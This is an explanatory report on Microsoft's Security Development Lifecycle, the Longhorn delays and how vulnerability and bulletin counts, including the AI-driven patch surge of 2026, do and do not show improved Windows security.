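The engineers came from Longhorn, the code name for the successor to Windows XP. Gates had called Longhorn a "big bet" and was especially keen on WinFS, a new way to store files that would let people search everything on their computer at once. In April 2004 Greg Sullivan, a product manager for Windows, told IT World Canada that Microsoft had "pulled resources from Longhorn development" to finish the service pack. The first test version of Longhorn moved from mid-2004 to early 2005. InternetNews' *Microsoft Keeps Longhorn Release Schedule Obscure* (2004) gives the previous target as late 2004, which would make the delay only a few months. Sullivan expected little long-term effect.

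Allchin remembered it as more serious. He told Guth (2005), in *Battling Google, Microsoft Changes How It Builds Software*, that he had to move top engineers to work on security problems in existing versions of Windows, and that "the ship was just crashing to the ground". But Longhorn had other problems, and its release date had begun to slip long before. The dates below come from BetaNews, IT World Canada and Guth.

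| When Microsoft gave the date | Planned release of Longhorn |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 2003 |
| April 2002 | Second half of 2004 |
| May 2003 | 2005 |
| March 2004 | Gates calls 2006 "probably valid speculation" |
| August 2004 | Second half of 2006, without WinFS |

The first two postponements came before work on Service Pack 2 began. According to Guth, Longhorn was failing because it was too complex. About 4,000 engineers added code every day, and when their work clashed, others often had to search thousands of lines by hand to find the cause. In July 2004 Allchin told Gates that Longhorn was "not going to work". The next month Microsoft dropped WinFS and started again from the code of Windows Server 2003.

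Thurrott writes in *Programming Windows* that Microsoft tried to blame the service pack for Longhorn's delay, but few people believed that such a large company could not work on both products at once. That view somewhat underrates the problem, because engineers who understood old Windows code well enough to repair it were hard to replace. Still, the diversion probably accounted for only months of a delay that lasted years. Some of the work also benefited Longhorn, because its new starting point included the server version of the same security improvements.

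Service Pack 2 was nevertheless a harder test of Gates's promise than the 2002 push. In 2002 Microsoft paused a product that was already late, for what it thought would be one month. In 2003 and 2004 it moved some of its best engineers off its most important future product for about a year to improve software that customers had already paid for. Meanwhile, Google was preparing a tool for searching personal computers, with some of the features that Gates wanted from WinFS.

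The halt was less risky for Microsoft than it would have been for most companies. Customers waiting for Longhorn mostly kept using Windows XP, and Guth saw little short-term danger to Microsoft's near-monopoly. A company that expected to lose its customers to a rival within months would have risked much more.

Security did not always come first in these years. Microsoft's tool for distributing patches inside companies could not show administrators what it had done, and Cooper complained that they would have to wait for Longhorn to get a better version. In August 2004 Cherry reported another delay to improved patching. That September, Allchin's deputies proposed software that would automatically reject code with too many bugs. Gates worried that it would be a "tax" on engineers and leave them too little time for new ideas. The deputies introduced it anyway, and a year later Gates said, "I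 wish we'd done it earlier."

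## How does the Security Development Lifecycle work?

The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is Microsoft's mandatory process for making software. It adds security tasks to every stage, from planning to fixing flaws after release. Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior managers approved it in 2004 and that it started that July. It replaced the security pushes of 2002, which upset every team's schedule and squeezed work that should have been spread over a whole project into weeks. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives the best account of the process.

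### Planning and design

At the start of a project, the product team asks the central security team for a security adviser, whom Microsoft's staff call a "security buddy". A serious design flaw is much cheaper to fix at this stage than a month before release. The adviser stays with the project until release, reviews its plans and sets security milestones based on its size, complexity and risk. If the security work falls behind, the adviser warns the team's managers.

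The team then writes a threat model for each component. The model lists the assets the component handles, such as customers' credit card numbers, and the interfaces through which somebody could reach them. For each asset, the team works out what could harm it and how likely that is, and then chooses a countermeasure. The countermeasure may be a new feature, such as encryption, or existing code that has to work correctly. If it is existing code, the team reviews and tests that code with special care.

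Suppose a program accepts one kind of message from anyone on the internet and another only from logged-in administrators. An attacker will target the first kind, because anyone who can send the second already controls the program. The team should therefore examine how the program handles public messages first, or require a login for those too.

Reading code line by line can miss this kind of problem. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard gives the example of a buffer overrun that Microsoft patched in 2007, in the Windows component that translates internet names into addresses. The overrun was a programmer's mistake, but strangers could also reach the faulty code from outside, when only administrators should have had access. Restricting access would have reduced the danger even if nobody had found the overrun.

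A team can also set stricter conditions for release. For example, if attackers are actively targeting the current version of a product, the team might delay the next one until outsiders have gone some time without reporting a flaw that the team hadn't already fixed.

### Measuring the attack surface

Product teams working to reduce their attack surface wanted to know how much safer the new version was than the old one. Howard asked several academics how to measure this and concluded that nobody knew, so he settled for measuring how much there was to attack. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) describes the method. His group went through past attacks on Windows and listed 17 kinds of target, including open network connections, services that start automatically, guest accounts and files with weak access controls. Each kind got a weight between 0.1 for a low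 threat and 1.0 for a severe one, and the score is in effect a weighted count of the targets.

| Version of Windows | Relative attack surface |
|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Windows Server 2003 with IIS 6.0 installed | 188.8 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |

By this measure Windows Server 2003 had half the attack surface of Windows 2000, and installing the web server added less than a tenth. Turning on the firewall in Windows XP cut the score by about a third.

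Howard warned that the score does not measure code quality and that comparing unrelated products with it makes no sense. A team could also cheat by putting several functions behind one entry point. Because the weights are a matter of judgement, half the score does not mean half as many successful attacks.

For everyday work, Howard recommends a simpler method in *Attack Surface*. A team should count its open connections, running services and user accounts every week and compare the totals with a baseline. If a second open connection appears, somebody has to explain which function needs it, why it is on by default and whether it requires a login. Engineers who know about the count will try not to raise it.

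Howard's rule for defaults was that a team should consider turning off any function that fewer than 80 per cent of customers use, and make it easy to turn back on. If the function turns out to be faulty, an administrator might then have to patch only the 4 machines that use it instead of the 400 that have it installed. Teams should do this early, because other parts of a product come to depend on whatever is switched on. Windows Update, which delivers patches, stopped working when Microsoft locked down the web browser in Windows Server 2003.

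### Writing and testing the code

While writing code, programmers run static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in a program's text without executing it. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* describes two that Microsoft's teams used, PREfast for C and C++ and FxCop for .NET programs. Teams had to fix any security problem that either tool found.

Such a tool can find more bugs if programmers tell it what they intend. For example, a C function might receive a buffer and a number giving its length, but nothing in the language connects the two. Microsoft introduced a notation for marking that connection so the tool could look for code that writes past the end of the buffer.

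Microsoft also banned functions that programmers often misused. One of them, strcpy, copies text into a buffer without checking that it fits. Teams could not use it in new code and were supposed to remove it from old code over time. But a ban can't replace careful programming. In 2002 a colleague told Howard that he could write secure code with strncpy, a similar function that takes a limit on the number of characters. He sent an example to prove it, but he had miscalculated the size of the buffer, so his program copied nearly 90 characters into a space for five. The colleague called it a typo, and Howard replied that this was how buffer overruns happen. Microsoft later banned strncpy too.

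Teams also had to compile their C and C++ code with a setting called /GS, which makes a program check for some buffer overruns while it runs. The program places a secret value between the buffer and the stored address of its next instruction. An overrun that reaches the address normally changes the secret value too. The program detects the change and stops before running the attacker's code.

Testers used fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it fails. They might corrupt a valid picture file by swapping some bytes at random, making a number negative or far too large, or removing the marker that ends a piece of text, and then open it. A crash suggests that the program did not check its input properly. Lipner and Howard found that fuzzing often caught errors that static analysis had missed. It took more work, because testers had to adapt the tools to each file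 format and type of network message. They could never try every possible input, so they used the threat model to help decide where to begin.

People still had to read the code. When an outsider found a flaw in a released product, Howard's team asked why it had shipped despite the tools. Sometimes a tool had missed the flaw. In other cases, a tool had found it but wrongly ranked it as minor, or a person had seen the warning and dismissed it.

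Once the product was complete and customers were trying a test version, the team held a security push. Lipner and Howard admit the push came at this stage by historical accident, because Windows Server 2003 was at that point in early 2002. They kept the push there because reviewers could see the finished code, including old code that nobody had touched during the project. The team had to review all the top-priority code before ending the push. By 2007 Howard thought the age of code was the best guide to where its flaws were, better than its complexity or how often it had changed.

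### The Final Security Review

Two to six months before the software is finished, the central security team conducts a Final Security Review to check whether it is ready for customers. The product team first answers a questionnaire covering, for example, whether any component accepts connections without a login or runs with full system privileges. The reviewers then re-examine bugs that the product team had decided were not security problems. This is useful because a team close to its deadline has a reason to play down a bug. The reviewers also check the product for flaws recently found in similar software, including competitors' products, and for a major release they try to break in.

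Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was meant to show the product team and top management how well the software would resist attack, and was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". If the reviewers found many flaws of one kind, the team was supposed to go back to the stage that should have prevented them, and perhaps improve its training or tools, as well as fixing the flaws.

O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, a chapter from the two men's 2006 book, states that a product had to complete the review successfully before release. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a public guide to the process copyrighted 2012, explains what happens when the two sides disagree.

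A team that can't meet a requirement asks its adviser for an exception, preferably long before the review. The adviser may grant it if the overall risk is tolerable. The product then passes with exceptions, and the team has to deal with the remaining problems in the next release. If the adviser refuses and the two can't compromise, the adviser cannot approve the product and the team cannot release it. The team must then either meet the requirement or take the dispute to higher management. If the dispute goes to management, the adviser and the team write a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report normally goes to the executive who runs that part of the business and to the one responsible for security and privacy across the company.

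An adviser could block a release, but senior executives could overrule that decision. This was still a large change from 2001, when product groups could ignore security advice. Under the SDL, they had to put the risk in writing and find a senior executive willing to accept it. It is less clear what happened if the executives disagreed, and the one running the business would usually have had more reason to want the product released.

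Under the guide, a team that falsely claims to be exempt, or to have passed, fails immediately, and its executives are notified. The rules on known flaws are hard to reconcile. No product may pass with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity, yet a product that passes with exceptions may leave some security issues for the next release. Whether a product passed must have depended heavily on how the adviser classified its problems. Microsoft also warns that the guide does not describe its exact internal process, so practice may have been looser or stricter.

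### After release

Lipner and Howard did not expect any process to remove every flaw, so the last stage of the SDL deals with those that outsiders find. Microsoft's staff issue a patch and look for the root cause. They ask whether the mistake was in the design or the code, whether it also affects other versions and why, and which test or tool could have found it. Howard reported in 2005 that Microsoft used the answers to update the SDL every 1 January and 1 July, so a mistake by one team could lead to a new rule for the whole company within months.

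The updates were also necessary because attackers kept inventing new methods. In October 2003 Microsoft repaired a flaw in the part of Exchange that lets people read their e-mail in a browser. In March 2004 a security company published a new kind of attack, and later that year Microsoft had to patch the same program against it. Microsoft's programmers could hardly have known to look for the problem before the company published it.

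### Who decides

In 2005 the SDL was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal or sensitive data, was used by organisations, or connected to a network. Howard told Naraine that this covered about 90 per cent of the products Microsoft shipped (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, 2005). The exceptions included games for young children, such as the Magic School Bus series, but even these were not allowed to weaken the security of the system they ran on.

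Howard said the order to comply came from Gates and Ballmer. Everyone who developed software covered by the SDL had to take security training each year, and Microsoft tracked attendance up to its vice presidents. It also planned to give executives regular figures on how well each team followed the process.

The central security team was the Secure Windows Initiative, which could only teach and advise before 2002. Under the SDL, it decided which parts of the process were compulsory, supplied the advisers, ran the training and the Final Security Reviews, and investigated reported flaws. Microsoft deliberately kept the team small compared with its engineering staff. Product teams wrote their own threat models and reviewed their own code with their own staff, while advisers were supposed to help them solve problems without taking over the work. This avoided the original mistake of asking two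 or three specialists to check all of Windows.

The team was small, so it had to limit what it asked of product groups. These groups worked in different ways, and Lipner recalled that his colleagues did not want to impose "needless mandates" on them. By 2007, anyone who proposed a new requirement also had to propose a way to automate it. This made the SDL practical for thousands of engineers, though it probably also favoured requirements that a machine could check over ones that needed an expert's judgement.

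### One flaw, several defences

A flaw from March 2003 shows how these measures could work together. The SDL did not formally exist yet, but Windows Server 2003, which went on sale about five weeks later, had gone through most of the same steps.

Microsoft (2003) announced the flaw in bulletin MS03-007. It was a buffer overrun in a core component of Windows, and attackers were already using it against web servers running Windows 2000. Unlike with Code Red and Slammer, no patch was available before the attacks began. The attackers sent a specially made request to IIS 5.0 through WebDAV, an extension that lets people edit files on a web server from another computer. WebDAV passed the request to the core component, which did not check it properly, and the attackers' code ran with full control of the machine.

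IIS 5.0 came with WebDAV switched on. According to Netcraft's *Three Quarters of Microsoft-IIS Sites Have WebDAV Enabled*, this left more than 6 million websites vulnerable when Microsoft announced a flaw that attackers could exploit through WebDAV. Many of the sites' owners had probably never used it. The patch also stopped Windows 2000 from starting on machines with certain earlier fixes.

Microsoft tested Windows Server 2003 and found that the flaw did not affect it. Even if it had, an attacker would have faced further obstacles.

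| What the attacker needed | Windows 2000 Server | Windows Server 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the core component | Present | Not affected |
| A running web server | Installed automatically | Only if an administrator installed it |
| WebDAV | On | Off until an administrator turned it on |
| A chance to run code after the overrun | Yes | The /GS check might have stopped the program |
| Powerful privileges | Full control of the machine | Those of the account running the web application |

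The two defaults in the middle are well documented. Howard used WebDAV as his example of a feature that could have a flaw without putting most customers at risk, and Microsoft's *More information about the IIS authentication bypass* (2009) confirms that IIS 6.0 shipped with WebDAV disabled.

The evidence for /GS comes from Blaster, a worm that spread in August 2003. The flaw it used was the first in Windows Server 2003 that Microsoft rated critical, as InformationWeek's *Microsoft Warns Of 1st 'Critical' Flaw In Server 2003* reported. But Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that the /GS check detected the overrun and shut down the service under attack. The server lost an important service, but the worm could not take over the machine. It is less clear whether the check would have caught the March overrun, because /GS does not detect every kind of overrun.

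Limiting a program's privileges reduces the damage attackers can do when all other defenses have failed. In 2004, a flaw in Crystal Reports, another company's program for producing business reports, let attackers read and delete files. Howard noted that they could read files but not delete them when the program ran under the restricted account Microsoft had chosen for .NET web applications.

These defences had gaps. Four days after the bulletin, David Litchfield, who had found the flaw that Slammer used, warned that the web server was only one way to reach the faulty component (*New attack vectors and a vulnerability dissection of MS03-007*, 2003). He was writing about Windows 2000, but his point applies to the newer system too. Turning off WebDAV would not have helped against an attacker who came in another way, and it did nothing for customers who needed WebDAV and turned it on. In 2016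 attackers exploited a buffer overrun in the WebDAV code of IIS 6.0 itself, according to Trend Micro's *IIS 6.0 Vulnerability Leads to Code Execution*. Neither the push nor the Final Security Review had caught that flaw, and it had remained through 13 years of use.

### Which parts matter most

In 2005 the central team agreed that threat modelling was the most valuable part of the SDL, because it guides the design, code reviews and testing. They thought that counting the bugs it finds understates its value, since a good threat model also prevents some bugs. They put much less faith in penetration testing, which they used in the Final Security Review to check whether the earlier work had succeeded. If the testers found many flaws, the earlier work had failed, and fixing only those flaws would leave similar ones in the product.

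Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this ranking rests on their staff's opinions and observations. Nobody had compared the same product built with and without threat modelling, and bugs that never existed can't be counted. Howard's emphasis also shifted. In 2004, in Microsoft's *Security issue of MSDN is out today*, he called reducing the attack surface "just as important" as threat models, training and testing. In November 2005, when Microsoft's press office asked him which element was most important, he said it was the commitment of top management. Two years later he answered the same question with "everything". The case against relying on penetration testing is stronger, because it follows from Anderson's arithmetic about bugs.

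### Frequent releases and AI

In 2005 Microsoft still released most products every few years, so a team could plan for one push and one final review. Howard already thought the SDL could work with faster methods. A team working in short cycles could replace a long specification with a single page, as long as the page covered security. Today Microsoft requires the SDL for all its software products. It says it has adapted the process for AI and other technologies, but it does not describe those changes on its overview page.

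For software that changes constantly, Microsoft now requires a final security and privacy review of new features and "material changes" before their release. This avoids reviewing the whole product for every small update. But somebody has to decide which changes are material, and a dangerous change that looks minor could reach customers without a final review.

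## Did the number of vulnerabilities fall?

Microsoft issued far fewer security bulletins for the first products it built with its new process than for earlier versions. In several cases, the number fell by three quarters or more. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include only the flaws people found, which depends on how hard people searched as well as how many flaws there were. In 2026, searching with AI raised the number of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly patches from about 200 in June to 1,413 in October, so two decades of earlier searching had missed a great many.

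### What Microsoft's staff counted

The best-known comparison is between Windows 2000, which Microsoft built before the security push, and Windows Server 2003. In a 2004 post on a Microsoft blog, Howard counted the critical and important bulletins for each system in its first 320 days on the market. He also counted bulletins for SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000 before and after the service packs that contained the results of their security pushes.

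Jeff Jones, another Microsoft employee, later compared Windows XP with Windows Vista, which Microsoft had developed under the code name Longhorn. Datamation describes Vista as the first full operating system Microsoft built under the SDL from the start. Jones published his report on Vista's first year in January 2008, and he counted vulnerabilities instead of bulletins.

| Products and unit | Period | Before | After |
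|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, critical or important bulletins | First 320 days of each | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins | 15 months on each side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, bulletins | 21 months on each side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista, vulnerabilities fixed | First year of each | 65 | 36 |

In their 2005 paper, Lipner and Howard charted the two server systems over a full year. Naraine gives the totals as 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which are hard to reconcile with Howard's 40 and 9. Howard's 320 days for the newer system ended in early March 2004, so another 15 serious bulletins would have had to appear in the last six weeks of its first year. The larger totals probably count vulnerabilities, since a single bulletin that Microsoft issued in April 2004 covered many of them.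 In November 2005 Microsoft also claimed 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year, which is close to the 61 per cent drop from 62 to 24. If so, vulnerabilities fell by about 60 per cent, while bulletins fell by 78 per cent.

The same paper compares SQL Server over the 24 months before and after the service pack, and Exchange over the 18 months before and after, but it shows the results only as charts. Naraine wrote that the numbers for these two products "are the same" before and after. That contradicts Howard's counts and the paper's conclusion that both products improved, so Naraine may have meant that the numbers followed the same trend.

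Microsoft's web server, IIS, had the best record. Howard reported that IIS 6.0 had needed no security bulletins in nearly a year, and he and Lipner later counted one bulletin in two years, for a flaw in WebDAV, which was off by default. Neither gave a comparable figure for IIS 5.0, though Pescatore of Gartner had complained in 2001 that patches for IIS arrived almost weekly. But the low count did not mean the code was free of flaws, because IIS 6.0 already contained the buffer overrun that attackers exploited in 2016.

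In their joint paper, Howard and Lipner called it "premature" to make conclusive claims and noted that the samples were small. But in a magazine article later that year, Howard's answer to whether the SDL works was "a resounding Yes!", and he said, without giving data, that it cut security defects by about 50 to 60 per cent.

The bulletin totals for all of Microsoft's products support the company's account less well. RCPmag's *Microsoft Issues 3 Patches, 1 Fixes Critical SQL Flaw* (2002) gives 100 bulletins for 2000 and 60 for 2001. Naraine gives 72 for 2002, 51 for 2003 and 45 for 2004. The biggest fall came in 2001, before the Gates memo, and the number rose in 2002, the year of the security pushes. Bulletin counts alone would make 2001 look like a good year, even though it was the year of Code Red and Nimda.

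### Problems with the comparisons

Microsoft employees made all of these before-and-after comparisons and decided what to count. The odd periods probably weren't chosen to flatter the company, since they seem to reflect how much time had passed when Howard was writing. The severity ratings are more worrying. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), also by Howard, explains that the company introduced the rating "important" only after Windows 2000 came out, so its staff re-rated the old bulletins. They knew which system each bulletin affected and which result would please their employer. Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned* reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, said he counted differently from Gates, who had quoted the same figures in a letter to customers.

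A flaw's severity also depends on the system that contains it. The April 2004 bulletin rated one flaw critical on Windows 2000 and Windows XP but low on Windows Server 2003, although all three systems contained it. A count of serious bulletins would include this flaw for the older systems but not for the newer one. The lower severity benefits customers, presumably because the newer system gave attackers less opportunity to use the flaw. But some of the fall from 40 to 9 may reflect safer settings and extra defences rather than fewer mistakes in the code.

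The number of bulletins is a poor measure of the number of flaws because one bulletin can cover several. If Microsoft covers ten flaws in one bulletin instead of spreading them over three, the bulletin count falls by two but the number of flaws stays the same. The move to monthly releases in October 2003 may have encouraged this bundling, because fixes for related components were more likely to be ready for release on the same day.

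Bulletin counts mostly leave out flaws that Microsoft found itself. Bulletins usually followed reports from outside the company, and Lipner and Howard describe their result as a lower rate of "external discovery". Microsoft could put repairs from a security push into a service pack or a new version without issuing a bulletin, in which case neither the "before" nor the "after" figure would include those flaws.

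Another weakness of the service pack comparisons is that they follow one product over time. By the start of the second period, outsiders had been searching the same code for longer and had probably found the easiest flaws. Microsoft also ordered the pushes after a bad period, and a product will often do better after an unusually bad year even if nobody changes anything.

Comparing new versions with old ones avoids some of this, but new versions contain old code. Microsoft restarted the Vista project from the code of Windows Server 2003, although Datamation thought Vista was largely a rewrite. The flaw behind the Blaster worm was in four versions, from Windows NT 4.0 to Windows Server 2003. In eWeek's *Critical Flaw Leaves Windows Server 2003 Vulnerable*, Jones, then a marketing director for Trustworthy Computing, called the failure to catch it in the push "a process issue" and said that the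 target had been zero vulnerabilities. Inherited code can also make a new version look more secure, because outsiders may have spent years removing flaws from that code for free.

None of Microsoft's comparisons had a control group, meaning a similar product that did not go through the new process. Oracle's database comes closest. Litchfield, the outside researcher who found the flaw behind Slammer, compared Oracle's database with SQL Server in 2006. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes him as saying that SQL Server's flaw count had been very low since 2002 because Microsoft used what it learned from each mistake to improve its process. As far as he could tell, Oracle had no such process and was "making the same basic mistakes". The same researchers were examining both products in the same years, so a general loss of interest in databases can't explain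 the difference. But the products also differed in size and design, and a single pair can't prove much.

Bekker (2004), in *Analyst Firm Questions Security of Windows 2003 for Critical Applications*, reports that the Burton Group also thought Microsoft had clearly improved its server system, though the firm still preferred Unix and Linux for critical work. Petreley (2004), in *Security Report*, avoided the problem of totals by grading the severity of the 40 most recent flaws in both Windows Server 2003 and a version of Linux. This design is better for choosing between two systems, but it can't show whether Windows had improved.

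### Why fewer reports need not mean fewer flaws

A simple model separates the number of flaws in a product from the number that people find. Let V be the number of flaws present and E the amount of search effort, measured, say, in weeks of a researcher's time. Let λ be the chance that one unit of effort finds any particular flaw. If λ is small and the same for every flaw, the chance that a flaw survives the whole search is e^(−λE). The number found is then:

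flaws found = V(1 − e^(−λE))

The figures below are invented. Product B has half as many flaws as Product A, but people search it four times as hard.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present (V) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Search effort times chance of discovery (λE) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share of flaws found | 9.5% | 33% |
| Flaws found | 95 | 165 |
| Flaws left | 905 | 335 |

A customer who saw only the reports would think Product B was worse, although it started with half as many flaws and ended with little more than a third as many.

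The number of bulletins can also fall without the software improving. When people find only a small share of the flaws, the number found is roughly V times λE. The 78 per cent fall in Microsoft's bulletins could therefore come from an equal fall in the flaws present, an equal fall in λE, or a combination of the two. It seems unlikely that search effort fell that far. Windows Server 2003 had fewer users in its first year than older versions, and it ran only on servers, so researchers may have found it less interesting. But more people were looking for flaws in Microsoft's software in 2003 than in 2000, because the worms had made such flaws famous. The fall probably reflects a real improvement, though the bulletins are not enough to determine its size.

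Some of that improvement may have been in λ. A flaw in a function that is switched off, or that only administrators can reach, is harder for outsiders to find and less useful to them. Lipner seems to have come to a similar view. In 2005 he and Howard had used bulletin counts as their main evidence. But in Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), under a headline against judging the company by its bulletins, he said the SDL's biggest gain was that exploitable vulnerabilities had become less common. He credited both better code and a smaller attack surface.

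The model predicts that if people keep searching equally hard and the owner repairs what they find, new reports should become rarer as V shrinks. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for such a decline in public records of flaws in several operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear sign of one. He concluded that the supply of flaws might be so large that removing a few made little difference, while each published repair showed attackers where to look.

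Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result a year later in *Milk or Wine*, a study of whether software security improves with age. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Because its full history is public, they could trace each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws in the oldest code became significantly rarer, but slowly. The median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point, and 62 per cent of all the flaws reported were already present at that point.

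Neither study tested the SDL or could measure search effort directly. The supply of flaws in OpenBSD may have shrunk faster than the reports did if researchers got better tools during those years, or more slowly if they lost interest in the old code. But the long survival times weaken any comparison that covers only a product's first year. In OpenBSD, a first-year count would have missed more than half of the old flaws that people eventually found.

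Some flaws in Windows lasted far longer. Twinkle (2026), an AI agent that works for the security researcher Matt Suiche, searched parts of the Windows 2000 source code, which had leaked in 2004. Four of the flaws it found matched ones that Microsoft had patched 6, 13, 23 and 25 years after Windows 2000 was released. The last to be patched was in the code that logs changes to the disk. It remained in successive versions of Windows until March 2025, by which time attackers were already using it. In another case, a comment in the code recorded that a programmer had removed a check on the length of incoming data in March 1998, and Microsoft did not restore the check until December 2006.

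These four flaws were selected from known cases, so they can't show how long a typical flaw lasts. But they all survived the 2002 push, and some survived two decades of the SDL, even though Howard ranked old code as the first priority for review. The 1998 comment suggests that finding such a flaw did not always take great skill. Someone had to read that line as an attacker would, and nobody did so among the tens of millions of lines.

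### The record patches of 2026

AI has now made that kind of reading easier. In *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*, Krebs (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Pavan Davuluri's warning that AI was making it possible to find "more issues, faster, across more code". Microsoft's own tool uses several AI models as agents to scan its products, according to *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026).

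| Monthly release, 2026 | Vulnerabilities, by different counts |
|---|---|
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 to about 620 |
| August | 394 to 421 |
| September | 972 to 974 |
| October | 1,411 to 1,415 |
| November | 1,090 to 1,235 |

Krebs (2026) points out in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that in November 2025 Microsoft was fixing about 100 vulnerabilities a month on average. By November 2026 it had fixed more than 5,100 that year. The October release alone contained more fixes than all of 2025, which had just over 1,100.

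The totals differ mainly because people disagree about what belongs in a monthly release. Rapid7 (2026) gives 200 for June but leaves out 360 flaws in the code that Microsoft's browser shares with Google's. Microsoft stopped listing these flaws one by one because there were so many. For November, Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, takes the figure of 1,094 from Microsoft's release note. Muncaster's (2026) figure of 1,235, in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, may include flaws in other companies' code that Microsoft's products use. He calls November a record, but his figure for October was higher.

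The count for August is the least clear. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, repeats a figure of about 620 vulnerabilities, while Cybersecurity News (2026) counted 394. The higher figure more likely belongs to July. Childs (2026) has been analysing these releases for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects reports of flaws, and asked in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* whether the exact number still mattered.

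The change in what Microsoft counts matters more than these discrepancies. It now lists each CVE separately instead of issuing numbered bulletins, so the 5,100 patches of 2026 are not comparable with the 45 bulletins of 2004. In October it began to group related flaws into "risk cohorts" to help customers cope, which Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) welcomed as a return to the old bulletins. The early counts also mostly covered flaws that outsiders had found, whereas Microsoft found many of the new ones itself and in 2003 might have fixed them without announcing them.

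In the model, the surge must come almost entirely from λE, because Microsoft's programmers can't have made Windows seven times as faulty between June and October. A sudden failure of the SDL also wouldn't explain why other companies, which develop software in their own ways, released far more patches. Google fixed more than 900 flaws in June, and Adobe cited AI when it moved to two releases a month.

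Schneier expects the counts to keep rising as AI gets better at finding flaws, then to fall as the flaws run out. The drop from 1,413 in October to 1,094 in November may not be the start of that fall. Nobody can yet estimate how many flaws remain, because better tools or more computing power can raise λE from one month to the next. If Microsoft had searched equally hard for the October and November releases and added no new flaws, the model would give about 3,750 flaws left after November. But the same calculation would have failed in the summer. The drop from 570 in July to about 400 in August implied that only about 940 flaws were left, and the September release alone fixed more than that.

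The surge shows that Microsoft's products still had many flaws in earlier years, when the counts were low. Thousands remained in software that had gone through threat modeling, automated scans, a security push and a Final Security Review. The 2026 totals don't show how much the SDL achieved. Without it, there might have been twice as many flaws for AI to find, or only slightly more.

Of the 1,093 flaws that Krebs counted in November, 535 let attackers gain more privileges on a machine they can already use, and only 63 were critical. This is roughly what one would expect if the SDL had worked as intended, since it told teams to concentrate on code that strangers can reach, but also if Microsoft's AI tools happened to start with the core of Windows, which accounts for many flaws of this type. CyberScoop (2026) quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, who thinks AI is creating "larger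 haystacks" without finding more needles, because few of the new flaws will affect most organisations.

The age of the faulty code would be better evidence. Microsoft could trace each flaw to the year a programmer introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, and divide each year's total by the amount of that year's code still in use. If code from after 2004 had far fewer flaws per thousand lines than code from the 1990s, even with AI searching both equally hard, that would be the strongest evidence so far that the SDL led programmers to write safer code. If the rates were similar, safer default settings and luck would have to explain most of the early improvement.

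## Did Windows become harder to attack?

Windows became much harder to attack through flaws in its code. Large worms became rare after 2004, and by 2019 only 2 or 3 per cent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched were exploited within a month of the patch. Customers' security improved less, because many criminals switched to attacking other companies' software or tricked people into installing malicious software.

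### Infection rates

Microsoft's main figures on harm come from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program it sends out every month through Windows Update. The tool looks for selected kinds of malware and deletes what it finds. Microsoft reports the number of computers cleaned per 1,000 runs, and by 2011 the tool was running on more than 600 million computers a month.

Newer versions of Windows usually had lower infection rates. gHacks' *Microsoft Report Confirms Lower Infection Rate On Windows 7* reports that in 2010 the tool cleaned 15.9 of every 1,000 computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, 7.5 running Vista and 3.8 running Windows 7. Rains's *Latest data shows newer versions of Windows have lower malware infection rates* gives 5.2 per 1,000 for Vista and 1.3 for Windows 8.1 at the end of 2014.

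The order reversed in late 2013. TechRadar's *Windows 7 and Vista 'more at risk' to viruses than XP* reported infection rates of 32.4 for Vista, 25.9 for Windows 7 and 24.2 for XP. Microsoft blamed Rotbrow, a program that got onto computers by deceiving users, and said the tool was still clearing a backlog of old infections. One piece of malware could therefore multiply the rate even if Windows had become no easier to attack.

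People with a new version of Windows may also have been more careful, or visited safer websites. Microsoft (2013) offers a partial check, because it counts computers that encountered malware separately from those that were infected. In the first half of 2013, 12 to 20 per cent of computers running each version encountered malware, but XP's infection rate was six times that of Windows 8. Differences in exposure can't explain a gap that large. XP users' slower patching might explain some of it.

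Most infections did not exploit vulnerabilities. Microsoft sorted the most common malware of the first half of 2011 by how it spread. About 45 per cent of infections needed the user to do something, such as open a file, and only about 6 per cent came from exploits. Another 43 per cent abused AutoRun, a function that could start a program as soon as somebody plugged in a USB stick or connected to a shared folder. These percentages are rough because Microsoft's researchers could not tell how malware had reached a particular computer. If a kind of malware could spread in four ways, they assigned a quarter of its infections to each.

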